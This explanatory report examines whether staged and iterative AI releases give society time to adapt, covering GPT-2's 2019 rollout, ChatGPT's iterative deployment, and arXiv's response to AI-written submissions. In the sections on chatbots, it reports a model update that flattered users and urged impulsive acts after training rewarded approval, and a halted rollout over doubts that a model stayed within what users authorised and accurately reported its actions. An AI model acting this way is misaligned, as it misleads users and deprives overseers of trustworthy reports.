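# Does staged deployment buy society time to adapt to AI?

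## What staged deployment is and how it is meant to buy time

Staged deployment means releasing an AI capability in steps. At each step, the developer may release a larger model, give more people access, or permit more uses. OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, made the practice famous in 2019 when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have since withheld some of their most powerful models from general use in other ways.

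Developers can find faults in an AI system before many people use it by releasing it to a small group first. A more ambitious claim is that a slow rollout also gives the rest of society time to prepare. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes this claim about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. The company argues that a gradual transition gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", to adapt the economy and to put regulation in place.

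### The forms it takes

A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can run the model. In the oldest form of staged deployment, the developer publishes the file for a small, weaker version first and the files for larger versions later. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes this way and studied possible harms between releases, partly with outside researchers, as Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

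Under restricted access, the file stays on the developer's servers, and only selected or verified users may run the model. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan gives the example of organisations that run critical digital infrastructure, which might get a new model before the public does and use it to find and fix vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use).

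The theory behind this arrangement comes largely from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and a model. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction stop the user from altering or rebuilding it to escape the use controls. GPT-2 does not meet this definition, because OpenAI handed over files and varied only how much it released. Shevlane calls this selective disclosure. He thinks it works badly for technology with both good and bad uses, because no amount of information lets a user do only the good things. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could not generate text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot.

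In iterative deployment, by contrast, the developer releases a series of models to the general public, each somewhat stronger than the last, and corrects problems as they appear. Only the increase in capability is gradual. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists giving "society time to adapt" among the aims of this policy, and contrasts it with the company's "outsized caution" over GPT-2. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes that history. He argues that GPT-2's gradual release was already iterative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

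The term "staged release" has changed meaning since 2019, when it meant publishing the weights of weaker versions before those of the full model. The forum post *Staged release* points out that discussion now mostly concerns models that stay on the developer's servers, for which the phrase no longer has a precise definition. It can mean offering a weaker version first, starting with few users, or initially switching off some functions, such as fine-tuning (further training of the model on examples the user supplies). An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) uses it to mean opening a model up in steps, with a research paper first, then access over the internet, and finally the weights. People who agree that staged release is wise may therefore have quite different delays in mind.

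The alternative to staged deployment is to release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall it, and Ramakrishnan notes that anyone with a little technical skill can train away its safeguards. But open release also lets independent researchers examine a model's internals, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that it can strengthen a society's resilience in ways that closed deployment cannot. Open release is therefore the natural comparison: staged deployment buys time only if it gives people longer to adapt than they would have had with the weights already public.

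### Toner's adaptation buffer

The adaptation window is the time between when a capability is first demonstrated and when anyone can use it without the developer's restrictions. Much of the recent thinking about it goes back to a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. She calls it the "adaptation buffer".

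She starts by noting that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. Regulators therefore have only a few very large computing clusters to watch if a policy targets the frontier, meaning the best models at any given time. But if it targets a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, they have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines.

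This is why Toner objects to nonproliferation, the strategy of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants but end up searching anyone's land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Inspections would become both more invasive and less effective. Toner treats the spread of a dangerous capability as a deadline for preparing, whereas some advocates of open models conclude that the danger needs no response. Before that deadline, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare, often without using AI, through measures such as disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, or training for the operators of power and water systems.

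Her buffer can start slightly earlier than the adaptation window, when someone can clearly forecast the capability. Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by keeping frontier models private for a while, which delays its end. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting better, so that it starts earlier. Her example of better forecasting is trials that measure how much a model helps a novice with biological weapons.

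Toner acknowledges that her disagreement with nonproliferation is narrower than her essay's title suggests, since many people who use the word want a delay of a year or two. She also acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, that a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public far more dangerous, and that her argument covers misuse by people, not loss of control over the AI itself.

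### What people would do with the time

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains why a model's release date could matter. The same model can fall above or below the threshold of acceptable risk, depending on how resilient society is when the model is released. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what raising that resilience involves. It defines societal adaptation as changes outside the model that reduce the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Staged release changes the level of spread, so it is not itself adaptation, but Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt.

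They sort the rest by where it interrupts the path from a model to a harm. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing messages, emails tailored to deceive a particular person, in order to steal documents from an arms manufacturer and sell them to a foreign state. The company can avoid some of these attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff, installing tools that flag suspect messages, and letting very few people open the sensitive files. If the theft succeeds anyway, the harm can still be partly remedied. False documents planted on the server beforehand make the stolen files less useful, and the government can discourage people with the unwritten know-how from working for the buyer.

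Choosing among such measures takes a cycle of three steps: identifying and assessing the risk, working out and comparing possible responses, and putting the chosen ones into effect and measuring the result, which leads back to the first step. The cycle works better when information arrives earlier. Bernardi and colleagues mention two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure against cyberattack before AI tools for finding vulnerabilities had spread. The framework sorts measures but makes no claim about how well they work, so it cannot show that extra time helps.

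### Four premises

The claim that staged deployment buys society time to adapt rests on four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. The delay is real, because nobody else supplies the same capability in the meantime.
2. Somebody can observe what is coming.
3. The people who observe it are able to act.
4. They do act, and would not have acted as soon without the delay.

A leak can end the delay early. Stability AI, a British company, planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later. A competitor can also end the delay by releasing an equally good model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber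 capabilities. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of release, the benefit of early access comes from the gap between what defenders and attackers have. By that reasoning, delaying release has no benefit if attackers have an equivalent model.

Observers may well miss an important capability before the delay ends. A little fine-tuning or extra software around the model can raise its performance considerably, and the best ways of drawing out a dangerous ability may become clear only after release, according to Ramakrishnan. A few dozen testers will miss things that a million users find. Tighter access delays wide use more effectively but leaves fewer people to observe the model. Iterative deployment provides many observers, but they include attackers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview, Toner accepts iterative deployment provided the developer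 is confident that a release will have no severe and irreversible consequences.

Whether observers can act in time depends on what they have to change. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a few weeks may be enough for a company that controls its own software, whereas vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer. Even software can be slow to fix. In the same interview, Toner expects a teenager in a basement to use a newly released model for an attack much sooner than thousands of infrastructure operators can work through their old code. The people in danger may also lack access to the models. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models most capable in cybersecurity, and that no such list can anticipate who will be attacked next.

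The last premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns what would have happened without the delay. Many known remedies go unused. Bernardi and colleagues attribute this to poor shared understanding, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination, and they note that measures against smoking came decades after people widely understood the harm. A delay might even slow adaptation. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the effort to keep advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from repairing infrastructure. People may also act fastest once a capability is public and they can no longer ignore it. If a company patches its software after a developer delays a release, the delay could have sped up the patch, slowed it or made no difference. Comparing that company with a similar one that had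 no delay would help show which, but AI releases rarely allow such a comparison.

### Regulatory sandboxes as a second source of evidence

Regulators have run a related but more orderly kind of trial called a regulatory sandbox, in which chosen firms test a product for a limited time under supervision, often with a derogation, a temporary exemption from a particular rule. A milder version, the innovation hub, advises firms with new products but relaxes no rules. The public is meant to benefit from regulatory learning, in which the regulator uses what it finds out to change a rule, its guidance or its supervision. The risk is regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to put the industry's interests above the public's.

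Sandboxes are useful here because they have run for about a decade in finance, energy and other fields, and researchers have evaluated some of them. They can show whether people learn from a supervised trial and then change something. They are much weaker evidence on whether a delay in AI is real, because a sandbox tests one firm's product under one regulator, who can usually end the trial. A general-purpose model reaches hospitals, schools, banks and criminals at the same time, no single regulator is responsible for all of them, and a rival's release can end the waiting period at any time.

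### Four questions for every case

Testing the argument on an actual release or trial requires asking four questions, and some answers will rest on stronger evidence than others. A comparison with similar people who had no delay can support a claim about cause. A count of patches or licences only describes what happened, and a developer or regulator reporting on its own success has an interest in the conclusion.

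- How long did the delay last? The developer's calendar is not enough, because the window closes when anyone can get an equivalent capability without restrictions.
- Who learned what? Knowledge that stays with the developer does little for a hospital or a legislature.
- Which practice or rule changed because of it? A report or a warning counts only if somebody then did something differently.
- Who gained? Restricted access leaves the developer deciding who gets a powerful tool first. Shevlane takes up the objection that this centralises power, and answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. Whether the benefits of a delay reach the public, or stop with the developer and the firms it chose, is something each case has to show.

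## The nine-month release of GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose, and OpenAI called the quality unprecedented. But according to the company's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, only about half its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus were reasonable. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

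OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate the production of abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions at first, and called the decision an experiment. It conceded from the start that other researchers could build the same thing, but believed that withholding the model would limit how many did so initially and give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. By November, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) also hoped that the delay had given the general public time to grow more suspicious of what it reads, as they wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the release.

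| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A first report and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

The August date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019), and the November date from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). The full release came 264 days after the announcement.

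### What OpenAI and its partners learned

OpenAI gave four academic partners early access to the larger models. The November report includes papers from two of them, Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute. The other two, at Oregon and Texas, were working on bias and detection. Under OpenAI's standard contract, a partner could use the model only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to hand over any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. Most of the evidence from these months therefore comes from OpenAI or from people working on its terms.

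Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2. In their early work, a person chose the better samples. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found such stories credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the follow-up, nobody selected the samples. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, each continuing the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 online survey workers each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

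The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full model. But if a developer compares each model only with the one it last published, every small step can look harmless, and OpenAI had set no score at which it would stop. The survey also covered only one news event, and Kreps and McCain ran it one model at a time, so the three groups of readers may have differed in other ways.

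Terrorism researchers at Middlebury tested whether extremists could adapt the model. They fine-tuned it separately on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings, generated about 50 texts from each version, and compared their keywords and topics with those of the sources. The texts mostly matched the intended ideology, but the researchers did not test whether they would persuade anyone. Grover, an existing detector, caught only a small share of the texts but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers therefore concluded that even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from the same network would be grounds for suspicion.

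OpenAI's own detectors improved over the nine months but fell short of the accuracy OpenAI thought they would need. The simple one from May judged texts by the words and word pairs in them. On unrestricted output, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. The November detector reached about 95% on the largest model, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in everyday use would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. Small error rates matter because honest writers greatly outnumber spammers on most sites. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human posts raises 50,000 false alarms per million, while one that wrongly flags 0.1% raises 1,000.

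The detection work also bears on an assumption behind staged release, that people can prepare for a large model by studying a small one. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on the largest model's output worked well on the smaller models' texts, but that training on small models' output made a detector worse at spotting text from large ones. OpenAI had partly solved this problem in May by publishing hundreds of thousands of sample texts from every version, including the two it was still withholding. Outsiders could therefore start building defences against the full model six months before OpenAI released it.

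### No misuse seen, or misuse prevented?

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse and a small number of explicit plans, but no sign that anyone had written code to carry them out. The people in these discussions showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to the press coverage in February, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that monitoring could not reveal what capable criminals or states were doing in private, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

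OpenAI saw no significant misuse in public places, but the pattern of releases gives some reason to doubt that the delay prevented any. If the delay had been holding misuse back, misuse should have risen as the stronger versions came out. From August anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model, whose text readers found almost as convincing as the full model's, and by November OpenAI had still seen no harmful use. A simpler explanation for the lack of misuse is that GPT-2 was not much help to spammers. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting it to produce consistently convincing messages still took a lot of human supervision. After two years of offering its later models over the internet, OpenAI wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

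However, interest among would-be abusers was highest just after the announcement, when only the weakest model was available, and had faded before the stronger ones were released. The delay may have outlasted a burst of curiosity, but nobody can test this because there was no all-at-once release of GPT-2 to compare it with.

### How much of the nine months was left

Other people were building the model long before November. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) described how he had done it as an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with this kind of model before. He spent about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money, while Google lent him the specialised computers for free. He planned to publish the result on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Solaiman and colleagues record that he changed his mind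 after talking to other researchers. His post had no benchmark scores, so it is unclear how close his model came to OpenAI's.

Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, did release the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. They and their colleagues published it in *OpenGPT-2* in August, shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model. The students too were new to language models. They adapted Grover's code, and their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the test datasets. They estimated that the computing, which Google again supplied, cost about $50,000.

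The Brown model appeared between 20 and 31 August, when 66 to 77 of the 264 days remained. A member of the public who wanted to download a model of this size and kind therefore waited a little over six months, and for the last quarter of the 264 days OpenAI was withholding something that was already available. The delay was shorter for anyone able to train a model. If Leahy's version was good enough, about half the period remained when he announced it in June. By 20 August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown replication as a case because a skilled attacker with enough computing power could have done the same before defenders were ready.

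Training costs were also falling. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculates that training a model of this quality cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026. That is an average fall of roughly 60% a year, a rate at which the cost would have nearly halved during the nine months of the release.

The delay lasted as long as it did partly because others chose to cooperate. Leahy held back his model, Hugging Face decided against releasing some of its own models, and the universities and institutes behind Grover at first withheld its larger versions. OpenAI could ask for this restraint but could not enforce it, and two students who disagreed were enough to end it. By November, language models larger than GPT-2 were already public, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

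### What outlasted the exercise

The clearest effect was on how AI developers talked about publication. OpenAI reported that the Grover team and Hugging Face had explicitly adopted similar staged approaches, and it began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups. This is OpenAI's account of its own influence, and some of the other teams might have been careful anyway. Solaiman found in 2023 that some researchers still recommended staged release. OpenAI did not repeat the method with GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which it kept on its own servers and offered to selected developers from June 2020.

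During this period, OpenAI also released detectors and sample texts, and a separate group of researchers built GLTR, a program that highlights suspiciously predictable words. It raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. It is doubtful that the delay helped, because researchers can build and test such a tool with a small public model, whether or not the large one is released.

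There is much less evidence of adaptation outside AI research. OpenAI testified to Congress in June 2019, spoke to defence and intelligence officials, and talked with companies that disinformation campaigns might target, but Solaiman and colleagues name no law, platform rule or newsroom practice that changed as a result. There is also no evidence that the public became more suspicious. The closest thing to a test is Kreps and McCain's follow-up survey from that autumn, months after the alarming headlines. Some respondents suspected "fake news", but none suggested in their written comments that a machine had written the story they read.

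The most widely used product of the episode may have been OpenWebText, a dataset released by the Brown students who defied the staged release. To train their copy of GPT-2, they had to rebuild OpenAI's unpublished collection of web pages. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023. The other gains also went mainly to people in the field. The four partners got early access, a few news outlets got a demonstration, and OpenAI got a great deal of attention.

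### Needless caution or cheap insurance

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that many academics thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Gokaslan and colleagues objected more specifically that large language models were the best available means of detecting machine-written text, so withholding them hurt defenders, while determined attackers could train their own. OpenAI's results weaken the claim about detection. Its best detector used a type of model that does not generate text, and it outperformed detectors of equal size built from GPT-2. Defenders needed the large model's output rather than the model itself, and OpenAI had published samples of that output in May. The claim about attackers is stronger, given how cheaply students copied the model.

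The case for the delay depends on what people knew in February 2019. Nobody had measured how convincing the text was or how well detectors worked, and OpenAI could publish the weights later but could never withdraw them once published. MIT Technology Review quoted Peter Eckersley, then research director of the Partnership on AI, calling the staged release "a useful experiment". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts that the feared harm did not occur, but argues that the worry looks silly only in hindsight. Waiting also did little harm, because researchers and software companies had usable smaller versions throughout and, from August, one nearly as good as the original.

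Jack Clark, who helped write both the announcement and the final report, took a position between these two in 2024. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that Clark thinks someone can be right about a future danger and still be very unlikely to get its timing right. Clark has grown wary of using imagined risks to justify present policy, but he stands by the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

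The argument revived in March 2025, when OpenAI attributed its "outsized caution" over GPT-2 to a belief, since abandoned, that artificial general intelligence would arrive in one sudden leap. Mowshowitz quotes the passage with the harsher word "disproportionate", so OpenAI may have softened it after publication. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that none of the caution came from expecting a sudden leap. He said the company had shared lessons at each step, as it now does under iterative deployment, and that many security experts had thanked it for its care.

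Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 largely support him. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing the risks of fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention a sudden leap to general intelligence. It also presented the release as practice for a time when safety concerns would restrict publication more often, which gives its later account some basis. Brundage's main fear, according to Nolan, was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people with concerns need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acts on them. Nobody had such evidence in February 2019, and none emerged during the nine-month release.

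## Chatbots released to the public in small steps

After GPT-2, OpenAI widened access to its models step by step. It let selected developers use GPT-3 through an interface that passed text between their programs and the company's servers. In November 2022 it launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try on the web, and in March 2023 it released the stronger GPT-4. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, defended this approach, writing that nobody could get AI right "with no contact with reality", as The Decoder reported. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" and the industry standard.

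### Why small steps might help

Releasing chatbots in small steps lets people learn about AI by using it instead of relying on forecasts. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it hard to plan for systems that nobody has used. A head teacher who has spent a month with a chatbot probably knows more about what it does to homework than one who has read a report on future chatbots. OpenAI also wanted to avoid situations in which society has only "one shot to get it right". If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, people should meet its problems while the stakes are fairly low and be able to correct them before the next one arrives.

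In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) restates the argument that society has to contend with each level of capability, understand it and integrate it, "and that requires time". Iterative deployment gives most people time to prepare for the next model but not for the one being released, because they first hear of that one on the day they can use it. So the policy helps only if the current model is a good guide to the next, and if the interval between them is long enough for somebody to respond. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

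By 2026, staged release could also mean restricting who got access. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had anticipated this in 2025, when it wrote that it might limit a risky model to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself.

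### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-documented case of OpenAI learning from public use is an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The fault came from a late stage of training, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update OpenAI made several changes, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

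OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch the sycophancy in a model update. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and launched it because they seemed to like it.

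That last trial was a small staged release, and it failed because it relied on much the same evidence that had helped cause the fault. People who reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training will also do so during a test. A longer trial with more users might have had the same result unless OpenAI had also measured something besides users' approval.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI could withdraw the update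 within about five days of starting the rollout only because the model ran on its own servers.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the user data looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. Its published specification for its models already had a whole section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025), but the company had lacked a test that enforced it.

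There is some evidence that OpenAI now takes its models' behaviour more seriously. In September 2026 it halted the rollout of a new model after safety tests raised doubts about whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately told them what it had done. Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but wanted independent oversight so that such decisions would not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

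Most of what is known about the April episode comes from OpenAI, and the practices that changed were its own. The company also learned that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not prioritised. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that few observers expected AI companions to become so common or sycophancy to cause some of the harm it did, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not happen. This supports OpenAI's claim that some problems appear only when people use a system, but it also means that the public discovers those problems by being harmed.

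### Nearly four years at arXiv

Scientific publishing offers an example of an outside institution whose response to AI can be dated. arXiv is the world's largest preprint server, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for journal review, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), written on arXiv's behalf, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, and moderators could easily spot anyone who far exceeded it.

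AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers led to almost 9,000 support requests. Submissions in the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. arXiv complained of thin papers and of "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several papers.

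On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter in every field to two papers a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take up moderators' time. The limit came 46 months after the release of ChatGPT, but counting from the release is harsh, since most of the surge in submissions came later. Counting from September 2024, when submissions were half as high, arXiv took about two years. Since 2024 it had also allowed each person no more than three active submissions at a time.

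arXiv called the new limit a stopgap that would "give us time to improve our moderation tools and procedures". Years of gradually improving chatbots had not given it enough time, or it had not used the time, so it had to ration submissions to get more. A sudden jump to the models of 2026 might have been worse, with submissions doubling in months. No comparison can show this, because every preprint server faced the same sequence of models.

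The early results of the cap are discouraging. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. One month of data cannot show how many papers would have arrived without the cap, but the rule has an obvious gap because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expected large collaborations to take turns submitting. The cap also doesn't limit growth from more people submitting one or two papers each.

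ArXiv can act faster than most institutions, and it announced the cap on the day the cap took effect. Pupils can use a new chatbot on the day it comes out, but a school system that wants to change how it examines them may have to revise its syllabuses, train its teachers and wait for a new school year.

### Does each release hurry the next?

A public release gives people experience with AI, but it also shows rivals what is possible and investors what it might be worth. If that makes the next model arrive sooner, society loses some of the time to adapt that the release was meant to provide. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make it significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

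Altman's own history of the company, *Ten years*, gives the objection some support. He recalls that the world took notice of ChatGPT, and much more of GPT-4, and that the technology then spread at unprecedented scale and speed. He also says that iterative deployment became the industry standard. But when several developers each release a somewhat stronger model as soon as it is ready, the public has to adapt to all of their releases, and no single company can set the pace by holding back.

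Competitors might have built and released chatbots even without ChatGPT. Students copied GPT-2 in 2019, which makes this plausible, but nobody knows how much later the race would have started. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition could do all of this without giving schools or courts more time to adapt.

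OpenAI has gained a great deal from the policy. It went "from nothing to a massive company" in three years, as Altman puts it, and it uses feedback from its users to improve its products. The public has gained early use of the technology. OpenAI's argument may still be right, but its own verdict on the policy as a safety strategy is weak evidence, because the policy also suits its business plan.

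### Fast models and slow institutions

GPT-4 followed ChatGPT by less than four months, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Few institutions can revise their rules at that rate. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's charitable arm, notes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that society took decades to make electricity safe and will have only years for AI. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball (2026), OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writing in a personal capacity, describes the urgent effort to disclose software flaws that AI systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure. He expects such emergencies to overlap and predicts that much AI policy will be made during a succession of these projects.

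Narayanan and Kapoor have the most developed reply. They regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, whose effects unfold over decades. They think institutions need to keep up with how people use AI, which changes much more slowly than the models do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, early adoption, and the later adaptation of people and organisations. Each stage takes time, because firms have to develop products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. If this is right, a hospital need not respond to every new model, and existing institutions can cope. Aalborg University tells students of Danish AI policy that, on this view, Denmark could rely more on adapting the rules it already has.

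The labour market has so far fitted this picture. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth is average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that looked easy to automate. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies.

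However, Kapoor and Narayanan do not extend the argument about slow adoption to misuse, because an attacker can do harm without going through an organisation's slow process for adopting a tool. The same reasoning seems to apply to arXiv, although no attack was involved. A researcher who uses AI to write more papers needs no new product, budget or permission from an employer, and the extra papers reach the moderators at once. Slow adoption protects an institution from changes that other organisations have to make first, but it gives much less protection from individuals who can change their own habits in an afternoon, and schools have many such people.

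To deal with misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They cite the early internet, where worms that spread from computer to computer caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and getting better at issuing patches, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also concede that the American government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience needs. It has yet to take concrete action even on auditing and transparency, which people on both sides of the debate support. So institutions may fail to adapt even if adoption is slow enough to give them time.

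### Models the public does not see

Iterative deployment can prepare people only for the models that developers release. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and some at both have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

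The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' results are public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Such announcements tell the public something about what is coming, but they don't give people the experience of using the models, which OpenAI's argument depends on. Keeping a model internal also doesn't confine its effects to the company. Mills also attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, to unreleased models.

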